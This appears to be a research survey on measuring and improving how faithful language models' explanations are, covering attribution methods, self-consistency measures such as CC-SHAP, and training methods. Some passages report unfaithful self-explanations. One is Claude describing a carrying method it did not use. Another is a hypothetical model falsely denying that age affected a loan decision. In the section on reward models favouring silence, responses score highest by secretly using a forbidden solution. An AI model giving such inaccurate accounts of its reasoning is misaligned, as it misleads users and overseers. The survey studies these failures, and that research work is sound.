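1. Train a model to predict only the label.
2. Extract the parts of the input that matter most to that model. These can be single tokens, pairs of tokens from the two parts of the input, or pairs of longer phrases.
3. Turn them into a graph in which each token is a point and links connect the important ones.
4. Insert a layer that processes this graph three quarters of the way through the encoder, and train the whole model to generate the label and an explanation together.

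The pairs can show joint effects that single-word scores miss. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a name that appears in both a claim and its evidence. The match between the two mentions supports the claim. In the e-SNLI example, a link between "asleep" and "giving" would mark the conflict.

Inside the network, a list of numbers $h_v$ represents each token $v$. In the main version of G-Tex, the graph layer updates it as follows:

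$$h_v^{new} = \sigma\Bigl(W\bigl(h_v \oplus \operatorname{mean}_{u \in N(v)} h_u\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of tokens linked to $v$, $\oplus$ joins two lists end to end, $W$ contains weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The representation of "asleep" would therefore carry information about "giving" into the remaining encoder layers and then the decoder.

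The training data consist of correct labels and human-written explanations. G-Tex makes the important tokens easier to use, but training does not directly penalise explanations that omit them.

### The inserted-word test

Yuan and colleagues measured faithfulness with a test that Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. The test inserts an adjective before a noun in the input. If the model's label changes, the adjective must have influenced it, so the new explanation should mention the adjective.

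Suppose a model judges that "A boy is holding a weapon" follows from "A boy is holding a gun", but changes its answer when "a gun" becomes "a plastic gun". An explanation that a plastic gun may not be a weapon passes the test, but an explanation that the boy may be holding something else fails.

The researchers made 16 altered versions of each input. They counted an input as unfaithful if, in at least one version, the inserted word changed the label but the explanation didn't mention it. They reported these cases as a share of all inputs and of the inputs whose label changed at least once. For comparison, they also trained models that received the same important tokens as a plain list at the end of the input.

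The table shows the percentage of unfaithful cases, averaged over five runs, for T5-large on e-SNLI and BART-large on ComVE. In ComVE, the model has to find the statement that violates common sense.

| Important tokens | e-SNLI, all inputs | e-SNLI, changed labels | ComVE, all inputs | ComVE, changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.68 | 47.70 | 70.50 | 91.09 |
| Single tokens, listed | 14.71 | 43.61 | 68.82 | 90.23 |
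| Single tokens, graph | 11.07 | 33.83 | 58.32 | 87.91 |
| Token pairs, listed | 20.60 | 54.36 | 69.43 | 89.80 |
| Token pairs, graph | 11.00 | 34.27 | 68.08 | 88.15 |
| Phrase pairs, listed | 13.19 | 42.86 | 64.35 | 95.17 |
| Phrase pairs, graph | 10.08 | 33.25 | 63.76 | 94.29 |

The share of all inputs with unfaithful explanations can fall because the explanations mention the inserted word more often or because the label changes less often. On e-SNLI, the first reason matters more. Without important tokens, labels changed for about 37% of inputs, compared with 30% with the phrase-pair graph. If labels had still changed for 37% of inputs, the unfaithful cases would have fallen from 17.7% to about 12.3% of all inputs.

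The drop on ComVE is larger, at 12 points, but most of it came from labels changing less often rather than from better explanations. With the single-token graph, labels changed for about 66% of inputs instead of 77%. Had that rate stayed at 77%, unfaithful cases would have fallen only from 70.5% to about 68%. The model became harder to sway, which is useful in itself, but when its label did change, its explanation still failed the test 88% of the time.

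The other results are mixed. With T5 on ComVE, the single-token graph reduced unfaithful cases from 69% to 57% of all inputs, but using either kind of pair raised them to about 76%. Yuan and colleagues note that every ComVE input begins with the same question, so links between the question and the statements carry little information. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the same version of G-Tex lowered T5's rate from 24.8% to about 22%. BART's explanations on ECQA failed in 100% of cases with every method.

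### Why a list of important tokens is not enough

Listing the tokens sometimes made explanations more faithful and sometimes less. On e-SNLI, listing phrase pairs reduced unfaithful cases from 17.68% to 13.19%, while listing token pairs increased them to 20.60%. On ECQA, all three kinds of list made T5's explanations less faithful, with between 25% and 33% of cases unfaithful.

One likely reason is that a list does not show which words are paired. If "asleep" pairs with "giving" and "home" with "shelves", a list contains only the four words. This would explain why token pairs did worst as a list but almost as well as phrase pairs in a graph. Phrases lose less information in a list because neighbouring words stay together.

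A list is also more input text, so the model can ignore it, or the extra words can affect the label. The graph layer is harder to ignore because the representations of all linked tokens pass through it.

The comparison does not prove that the graph's content is responsible for the difference. G-Tex adds trained weights as well as information about important tokens, and on e-SNLI it also raised T5's accuracy from 84.5% to about 90%. Testing a graph with random links would help separate the effect of the added weights from that of the token information.

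G-Tex may identify the wrong tokens as important. It selects them using attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each token when it updates the representation of another. Unlike SHAP, integrated gradients and erasure, attention weights are not based on comparing the output with and without the token. Yuan and colleagues chose them because earlier research had found them more faithful on e-SNLI and ECQA, and left other attribution methods to future work. The weights also come from the label-only model in step 1, not from the final model, whose answer is being explained.

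Passing the test does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. An explanation can mention "plastic" without giving it the right role, and one that only repeats the input will always pass. An accurate explanation can also fail if it refers to "a toy" instead of "plastic".

Human ratings differed little between the versions. Three doctoral students rated 100 e-SNLI explanations from each version, built with a slightly different graph layer, on a seven-point scale. Average overall quality was 6.28 without important tokens and between 6.06 and 6.37 with them.

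### Feedback on a first draft

T5-large and BART-large each have fewer than a billion parameters. Most language models now have a different, decoder-only design, in which a single network reads the prompt and generates the answer one token at a time. Yuan and colleagues did not adapt G-Tex to decoder-only models, because in these models each new token depends on the representation of the previous token, not on a separate encoding of the whole input.

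Attribution is also harder for generated text. The scores must cover a series of tokens, so noise can accumulate and different methods can produce very different scores (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, 2026).

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) use attributions with decoder-only models without changing the network. The model answers a question and writes a first explanation. An attribution method then identifies the five input words that mattered most to the answer, and the model revises its explanation using these words, up to three times. Other methods change the model's weights. For example, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a model on its most influential words, and other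 work uses attributions to decide which explanations a model should learn to prefer.

The score of a word $w$ adds up the contributions of all its tokens $i$ to all the tokens $j$ of the answer $y$:

$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_{i \in w}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} |a_{i,j}|$$

Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling out, but it also removes the direction of influence. Suppose a model has classified "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative. The feedback may include both "boring" and "ok" without showing that "ok" counted against the answer. The model has to infer the direction and may get it wrong, the same error a narrator makes when it reverses a sign.

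Wang and Atanasova tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same three data sets as G-Tex. They took 1,000 inputs from each data set, made 20 altered versions of each input by inserting adjectives or adverbs, and examined every version that changed the answer. The table gives average unfaithfulness over the 12 combinations of model and data set.

| Explanation | Inserted word missing |
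|---|---|
| First draft | 54.81% |
| Most typical of 20 drafts | 49.74% |
| Revised after the model's own written critique | 47.58% |
| Revised with five words that the model named as important | 37.23% |
| Revised with five words from integrated gradients | 36.30% |
| Revised with five words from attention weights | 36.02% |

The improvement in these figures comes entirely from the explanations, which is an advantage over the figures for G-Tex. The model gives its answer before any feedback, so the same altered inputs change the answer whichever method produces the explanation.

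Wang and Atanasova also compare their best results with those of G-Tex. On ComVE, for example, their unfaithfulness rate is 44%, against 87% for G-Tex, but they warn that the comparison is not fully controlled. The G-Tex study also counts an input as a failure if any altered version of it fails, while Wang and Atanasova count each version separately, which is more lenient.

A list of important words clearly improved the explanations, but the most important result for grounding is that words from integrated gradients worked only slightly better than words the model named itself. The attributed words were better in eight of the 12 combinations, and by about one percentage point on average overall. They also took much more computation, since integrated gradients needed 500 steps for three of the models and 1,000 for the fourth.

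The model may be able to identify the words that influenced it, at least when the influential word is an odd adjective in a short text. But any list of input words could help somewhat. The inputs are often only a sentence or two long, so even five random words would sometimes include the inserted one. Wang and Atanasova did not compare against random words. The explanations also became longer with each revision, which makes them more likely to contain any given word. Length cannot fully explain the improvement, however, because the written critiques led to even longer explanations that improved less.

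### Explaining why a model is uncertain

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach to explain a model's uncertainty instead of its answer. Its system, CLUE, gives a language model a claim and two pieces of evidence. CLUE uses attention weights to find pairs of phrases that matter to the model's verdict, and GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE then adds the three most important pairs to the prompt for the explanation.

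A second version of CLUE also reduces the attention that parts of the network pay to all text outside the phrases. This gives the phrases more influence, but the change is already in place when the model generates its verdict, so it could alter the verdict that the phrases were supposed to explain.

The test again inserts words, then measures how much each one changes the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentions the words that change it most. Uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities for the three verdicts (supported, refuted or neutral), so it is highest when all three are equally likely. A positive correlation means explanations tend to mention the more influential words.

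Sun and colleagues tested three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters on two data sets. Without the phrase pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to −0.03, even though the prompt included an instruction to point out conflicting or supporting phrases. With the pairs, they ranged from 0.005 to 0.089, and with altered attention, from 0.020 to 0.102. CLUE raised the correlation in every case, but even a correlation of 0.10 is weak, since it accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

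Part of the problem is that the models' explanations left out most of the phrase pairs they were given. Explanations generated with altered attention covered at most 44% of the pairs, and those generated from the prompt alone covered at most 34%. CLUE also gives the model GPT-4o's labels for how the phrases relate, so some of the improvement may come from the labels rather than the attributions.

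### Refinement without attributions

*FaithLM* (2024) instead improves explanations by testing them directly. One language model explains a second model's answer, then writes a statement with the opposite meaning. The second model answers the question again with the opposite statement added to the prompt. If its answer changes, the method treats the original explanation as faithful. Otherwise, the method gives the first model its earlier attempts and their scores to write a new explanation, for up to 20 rounds.

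In one example, a model answers "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, and explains that similar poles push each other away. When the prompt states that similar poles pull each other closer, the model answers "yes", so the explanation passes the test.

The experiments used GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 to explain the answers of two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. After 20 rounds of refinement, the explanations scored higher than unrefined ones on three data sets. The method depends on the quality of the opposite statements. Automatic classifiers judged that at most 86% of the statements sampled from one data set, and at most 82% from another, contradicted the original explanation.

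*FaithLM* can test explanations that cite facts missing from the question, which attributions cannot do. For example, the question does not state that similar poles repel, so scores for its words cannot show whether the model relied on that fact.

A serious weakness of the test is that a statement can change the model's answer even if the model did not originally rely on the opposite of that statement. Almost any model that follows its prompt would answer "yes" if told that similar poles attract, whatever had led it to answer "no". Because the search continues until the answer changes, it favours explanations whose opposites readily change the answer, and these explanations may not describe how the model reached its original answer.

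## Comparing the inputs behind an answer with the inputs behind its explanation

Attributions can also test an explanation without changing it. A language model generates its answer and its explanation from largely the same prompt, so an attribution method can score each word of the question for its influence on the answer and again for its influence on the explanation. If a word influenced the answer most but hardly affected the explanation, the explanation may have left out something important to the answer. Researchers call agreement between the two sets of scores self-consistency.

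### Attribution for generated text

An attribution method needs a single number to explain. For a classifier, this is usually the output for one label. For generated text, it can be the log-probability of the whole output:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the output token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the output tokens before it. The output text stays fixed, and each prompt token gets a score for how much it raises or lowers this number.

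Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. Masking "sails" in the prompt lowers the token probabilities to 0.4 and 0.25, and the answer's probability to 0.1. Under erasure, "sails" scores $\log(0.4/0.1)$, or about 1.39. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines its scores as log ratios of this kind, in which the masked token could have been any token in the vocabulary.

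*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that applies LIME, Kernel SHAP and other methods to any output the user specifies, even if it isn't the model's most likely output. A researcher can therefore measure how much each part of a prompt contributes to an answer, then do the same for several different explanations of that answer.

These scores cover only direct influence, but each output token also depends on the output tokens before it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces the indirect influence as well. Suppose 80% of the influence on the second output token comes from the first output token, and 10% each comes from prompt words A and B. A and B have equal direct influence. But if 90% of the influence on the first output token came from A and 10% from B, then A's total share of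 the influence on the second token is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 82%, and B's is 18%.

The comparisons below use only direct influence. Leaving out indirect influence affects a paragraph of explanation more than a one-word answer. The prompt for the explanation also usually includes the answer, so a question word that influenced the explanation only through the answer may get a low score.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a measure of self-consistency called CC-SHAP. It has four steps:

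1. For each output token $t$, estimate the Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ of every prompt token $j$.
2. Divide each value by the total absolute value for that output token, $r_j^t = \phi_j^t / \sum_i |\phi_i^t|$, so that all output tokens are on the same scale.
3. Average $r_j^t$ over the tokens of the answer, and separately over the tokens of the explanation. Each prompt token now has one score for the answer and one for the explanation.
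4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores. It is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The average scores ranged from −0.37 to 0.35, so the inputs behind the answers and the explanations matched weakly at best. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the versions without chat training. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, for example, Mistral 7B averaged −0.08 without chat training and 0.18 with it. They found no clear relationship between score and model size.

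CC-SHAP also works on models whose answers rarely change. Most other tests edit the prompt or the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes as it should. GPT-2's answers changed so rarely after such edits that on e-SNLI it scored 0% on three tests and 100% on two others, so these scores are weak evidence about its explanations.

The main drawback is cost. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so hundreds of thousands of explanations would take years on one machine.

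### Comparing scores or ranks

Cosine similarity depends on the size of the scores, while Spearman correlation compares only their order. The following invented scores are for the question "What kind of weather fills a boat's sails?"

| Prompt word | Score for the answer | Rank | Score for the explanation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sails | 0.60 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| fills | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
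| boat | 0.15 | 3 | 0.10 | 4 |
| weather | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 3 |

Each word's two ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4. For $m$ words with rank differences $d_i$, the Spearman correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6$$

The cosine similarity is 0.80. If "sails" had scored 6 for the answer instead of 0.6, the cosine similarity would fall to 0.58, but the Spearman correlation would still be 0.6.

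### The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale by using attribution methods that need less computation. Their Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank contains over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations, with attribution scores for each. Two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, answered four sets of multiple-choice questions. ECQA and CODAH test common sense, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC test school science.

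For each question, the model chose an answer and then wrote five explanations in response to "Why did you make that choice? Explain briefly." The researchers computed scores with LIME, using 500 altered copies of each prompt, and with layer integrated gradients, which applies integrated gradients to a layer inside the network. They used 25 steps for layer integrated gradients, but Wang and Atanasova needed at least 500 for models of similar size, so the integrated gradients scores may be fairly rough.

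The table gives the average Spearman correlation for the worst of the five explanations, for all five, and for the best.

| Questions and model | Attribution method | Worst | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, 8B | LIME | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| ECQA, 8B | Layer integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ECQA, 3B | LIME | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Easy, 8B | LIME | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
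| ARC-Easy, 8B | Layer integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The attribution method affects the results more than the model or the questions do. A developer could describe the 8B model as moderately or barely self-consistent, depending on the method they chose.

The correlation also varies widely among the five explanations of a single answer. In one ECQA example, the 3B model answered "windy", mainly because of words such as "sails". Its explanations ranged from a correlation of 0.25 for one saying that wind fills sails to 0.08 for one that focused on calm seas. Some of this spread may be noise, since LIME estimates its scores from random alterations of the input. Scoring the same explanation several times would show how much the noise contributes.

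Parcalabescu and Frank had reported the opposite, that CC-SHAP hardly varied when a model generated new explanations. But they compared averages over 100 examples, in which differences between individual explanations largely cancel out. They also used cosine similarity, which varied little in the newer study too. For the 8B model on ECQA with LIME, cosine similarity averaged 0.077 for the worst explanations and 0.087 for the best.

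Self-consistency was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. The average Spearman correlations for correct and incorrect answers differed by at most 0.011, and neither was consistently higher. Users therefore shouldn't treat a high self-consistency score as evidence that an answer is correct.

### Training on the best and worst explanations

Admoni and colleagues used the bank to train the models. For each training question, they took the explanation with the highest Spearman correlation as the preferred one and the explanation with the lowest as the rejected one. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

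$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the preferred explanation, $y^{-}$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the original model. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. The loss falls when the preferred explanation becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training uses attribution scores only to choose the pairs, so the trained model can write its explanations without an attribution method.

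The next table shows the mean Spearman correlation on new questions from the same data set, using the same attribution method as in training. In the middle column, the trained model explains the original model's answers.

| Questions and model | Method | Original model | Original answers, trained explanations | Trained model for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, 8B | LIME | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
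| ECQA, 8B | Layer integrated gradients | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.437 |
| ECQA, 3B | LIME | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| ECQA, 3B | Layer integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.419 |
| ARC-Easy, 8B | LIME | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| ARC-Easy, 8B | Layer integrated gradients | 0.456 | 0.468 | 0.471 |
| ARC-Easy, 3B | LIME | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |
| ARC-Easy, 3B | Layer integrated gradients | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.462 |

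Training the model for both tasks raised the correlation in every case, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. Some gains look larger as percentages. For example, the paper reports a 92.6% gain for the worst explanations on ARC-Easy, where the correlation went from −0.019 to 0.018, both practically zero.

On ECQA with LIME, choosing the best of five explanations from the untrained 8B model gives a correlation of 0.313, compared with the trained model's average of 0.206. Choosing this way requires computing attributions for every new question, which training avoids, and taking the highest of five noisy scores exaggerates the benefit. Still, training captured only a small part of the difference between good and bad explanations.

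Models trained on ECQA or ARC-Easy also improved on CODAH and ARC-Challenge, by 0.015 to 0.026, when they wrote both the answers and the explanations. The results were mixed when they explained the original model's answers. On CODAH, for example, the 8B model's correlation fell from 0.195 to 0.183 after training on ECQA.

Accuracy changed little on the data sets used for training, but the 8B model trained on ECQA fell from 81.3% to 77.7% on CODAH. That drop is ten answers on a test set of about 280 questions, so it could be chance.

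Ordinary fine-tuning made self-consistency worse. When Admoni and colleagues trained the 8B model to imitate the preferred ECQA explanations without showing it the rejected ones, its mean correlation with LIME fell from 0.182 to 0.107, while DPO raised it to 0.206. They conclude that the model needs the contrast between good and bad explanations. The lack of contrast would explain why imitation helps less than DPO, but not why it lowers the correlation, since the model had written the preferred explanations itself. They report this comparison for only one model and one data set.

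A check on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters showed little or no effect, although Admoni and colleagues describe the result as the same pattern as in the Llama models. The correlation for the Qwen model's worst explanations rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

### Gains that do not transfer between attribution methods

Training with one attribution method did not improve self-consistency as measured by another. When models trained with layer integrated gradients were scored with LIME, the mean correlation changed by less than 0.005 in every case. Admoni and colleagues report similar results for models trained with LIME and scored with layer integrated gradients, and conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance.

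For 10,880 ECQA questions, LIME and layer integrated gradients picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three explanations overlapped by about 60%. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often. One method's training pairs were therefore essentially random when judged by the other method.

The preferences derived from LIME cannot be pure noise, because models trained on them scored higher on new questions. But the models may have learned something superficial that raises LIME-based scores, such as repeating certain words from the question. Admoni and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that cosine similarity also improved, although they trained only on Spearman correlation. However, both measures use the same LIME scores, so a quirk of LIME could raise both.

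Training on one test also does not always improve results on another when neither test uses attributions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models separately on four tests that alter a model's written reasoning, for example by adding a mistake or cutting it short. Training on one test improved the result on another in two thirds of comparisons (96 of 144). CC-SHAP required too much compute to use for training.

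### Self-consistency after quantisation

Developers often compress a model by quantisation, which stores its weights with fewer bits. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined how quantisation affects explanations from six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used three compression techniques, with 4 or 8 bits per weight.

They measured faithfulness with CC-SHAP and with a hint test, in which the prompt contains examples that favour a particular answer and an explanation fails if it does not reflect that bias. On average, quantisation lowered the pass rate on the hint test by 3.4% and CC-SHAP by 0.05. Larger models were generally more robust. But some versions changed far more than the average, and the two measures did not change together. These are results for e-SNLI:

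| Model | Version | Hint test passed | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Full precision | 90.0% | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4-bit, GPTQ | 41.8% | 0.895 |
| Llama 3 70B | Full precision | 87.0% | 0.741 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 83.4% | 0.278 |

After compression, the Qwen model failed the hint test more than half the time, yet its CC-SHAP score rose. The Llama model still passed the hint test most of the time, but its CC-SHAP score fell by more than half. Someone who ran only one of these tests would have missed one of the problems. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a compressed model for each intended use.

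The table also shows that CC-SHAP scores are hard to compare across studies. On the same data set, Parcalabescu and Frank found no model with an average above 0.18. Newer models may be more self-consistent, but differences in prompts or computation could also account for some of the gap.

### The same inputs, a false reason

The main objection to all of these measures is that an explanation can depend on the same words as the answer and still give a false reason. Mental arithmetic is a clear example. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's research, Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is between 88 and 97, and the other computes its last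 digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying a digit to the next column.

Both the answer and the explanation depend on "36" and "59", so a comparison of their inputs could give this explanation a high score even though it describes the wrong procedure.

An explanation that falsely denies using an input can cause the same problem. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's age and then writes "Age played no part in this decision." To write that sentence, the model probably draws on the age in the prompt. The false denial could therefore increase the agreement between the two sets of scores.

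Parcalabescu and Frank accept that self-consistency does not prove faithfulness, but they regard similar input contributions as necessary for it. This is doubtful, because a good explanation of a multiple-choice answer may get a low score if it also discusses why the other options are wrong, and so draws on words that had little influence on the choice.

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, note that even when an explanation is self-consistent, the model may have reached its answer in a different way from the one described. In their view, detecting this requires analyzing the model's internal workings.

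In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested how often CC-SHAP scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, as a good measure should. They made two altered versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version is altered to give Berlin as the capital of France and the other to give London. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but "because Berlin is the capital of France" is a faithful explanation only for the first. Random guessing would score the faithful explanation higher half the time.

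The table shows how often CC-SHAP did so for explanations given after the answer.

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| Analogies | 34.5% | 89.8% |
| Counting objects | 55.1% | 46.6% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 47.5% | 56.0% |

The results are close to chance on every task except analogies, and the analogy results are the least reliable because a separate check suggested that the alterations often failed there. The other measures tested did not reliably beat chance either. Zaman and Srivastava wrote the explanations to fit each alteration instead of using the models' own, which made the intended reason clear but the explanations less typical.

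The results are consistent with the objection. "Berlin is the capital of France" and "London is the capital of France" are responses to the same question, and a model may use the question's words in much the same way to produce either one. To find out which reason is behind a given model's answer, a researcher would have to change what the model has learned about Berlin or London and see whether its answer changes.

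## Training models to give explanations that match tests of influence

Yuan and colleagues used the inserted-word test only to evaluate G-Tex's explanations, but several research groups now also use the results of such tests to train models.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the model's answer from Jordan wanting to be helpful to Jordan wanting to take credit, so the model's explanation should mention the word. Unlike the test for G-Tex, the paper's method also penalises explanations that mention a word with no effect on the answer.

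Let $y$ be the original answer and $y'$ the answer to the altered input. The influence $I$ is 1 if $y' \neq y$ and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the altered part. Cheah and colleagues train with the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{if } M \neq I \end{cases}$$

This coarse form of erasure gives a yes-or-no result for one part of the input, whereas Admoni and colleagues trained on preferences derived from scores for the whole prompt. A yes-or-no result is easier to compare with a sentence of explanation, but it misses the influence of parts of the input that are redundant with each other. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", removing either word alone may leave the answer at "negative", and neither word would then count as influential.

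### One-word explanations from erasure

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, by Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), uses erasure to write the training examples. The word whose replacement by a placeholder most reduces the probability of the model's answer becomes the basis for an explanation in one of three styles. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the explanations are:

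- Attribution: the word "hate".
- Redaction: the same sentence with the placeholder instead of "hate".
- Counterfactual: a sentence that should reverse the answer, "I love waking up early".

The researchers fine-tuned two Tulu-2 models, which are versions of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, on 50,000 of these explanations. They mixed in 10,000 examples from the models' earlier training to limit forgetting. To test an explanation, they edited the input as the explanation indicated and asked the model again in a new session. The table shows the share of explanations for which the edit changed the answer, before and after training. Sentiment140 consists of tweets, SNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and AGNews tests whether it can identify the topic of a news item.

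| Model and style | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, attribution | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.248 → 0.199 |
| 7B, redaction | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.237 → 0.323 |
| 7B, counterfactual | 0.173 → 0.241 | 0.076 → 0.170 | 0.087 → 0.249 |
| 13B, attribution | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| 13B, redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
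| 13B, counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations. Training on the correct labels for the same tasks had little effect or lowered the scores, so practice with the tasks does not explain the gains.

A score of 0.300 is probably close to the maximum. When the researchers checked 1,000 of the tweets used to build the training set, removing the word with the highest erasure score changed the 7B model's answer only 34.2% of the time. With two possible labels, if there is a word whose removal would change the answer, removing the highest-scoring word should change it too. So for the other two thirds of the tweets, removing a single word would not have changed the answer, and no one-word explanation of this kind could have passed the test.

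Training also changed the models' answers. After training in the attribution style, the 7B model's accuracy on AGNews fell from 75.0% to 53.2%, and the 13B model's fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. A model that is less sure of its answers may change them more readily when a word is removed, which would raise the score even if the explanations were no better, so the 13B model's gain on AGNews is doubtful. The gains on Sentiment140 are more convincing because accuracy rose there.

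Some of the improvement carried over to other explanation styles. Models trained only to name the important word in a tweet also became better at redacting it and at writing a counterfactual. However, some comparisons between styles use fewer than 50 explanations. Transfer to other tasks was weaker. For the 13B model, attribution training on tweets raised the score by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on AGNews, while training in the other two styles did not reliably help on new tasks.

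### When a reward model favours silence

Ordinary training can make explanations less faithful. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it cannot detect whether the explanation describes how the language model reached its answer.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied this problem in two tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. In the maths task, the prompt includes the solution and an instruction not to use it. In the bias task, the model chooses "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a stated occupation, such as a toolmaker, and the prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

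The reward model gave high scores to correct maths answers, but lower scores if the response admitted using the solution, so a response could score highest by using the solution without saying so. When Ferreira and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

To address this, they run the model again without the forbidden cue. They replace the solution with one for an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". If the answer changes, they add a note such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the response before the reward model scores it. They tried adding the note whenever the answer changed, and adding it only when the original answer was the correct or stereotypical one and the new answer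 was not.

They then trained the language model with DPO on the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. An explanation counted as unfaithful if it did not acknowledge the cue and the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations for reward models of two sizes, with the language model always choosing the most probable next token.

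| Training | Maths, 8B reward model | Maths, 27B reward model | Bias, 8B reward model | Bias, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Note after any change | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Note only if the cue helped | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

In the bias task with the larger reward model, ordinary training raised the rate from 13.7% to 20.8%, and the note lowered it to between 10.7% and 12.3%. The gains in maths were small, and in one case the note made the rate slightly worse. This is probably partly because a maths answer can also change from one wrong option to another, which triggers the first kind of note even though the solution did not help.

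The note mainly discourages use of the cue. Ferreira and colleagues added it to every response whose answer depended on the cue, including responses that already admitted this. This removed the advantage of leaving the cue unmentioned but did not reward responses for admitting its influence. In the bias task, the trained models relied less on the occupation, and when they did rely on it, they usually acknowledged it more often. The method also requires someone to know in advance which cue to test and how to remove it cleanly.

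### Training the reasoning or the final answer

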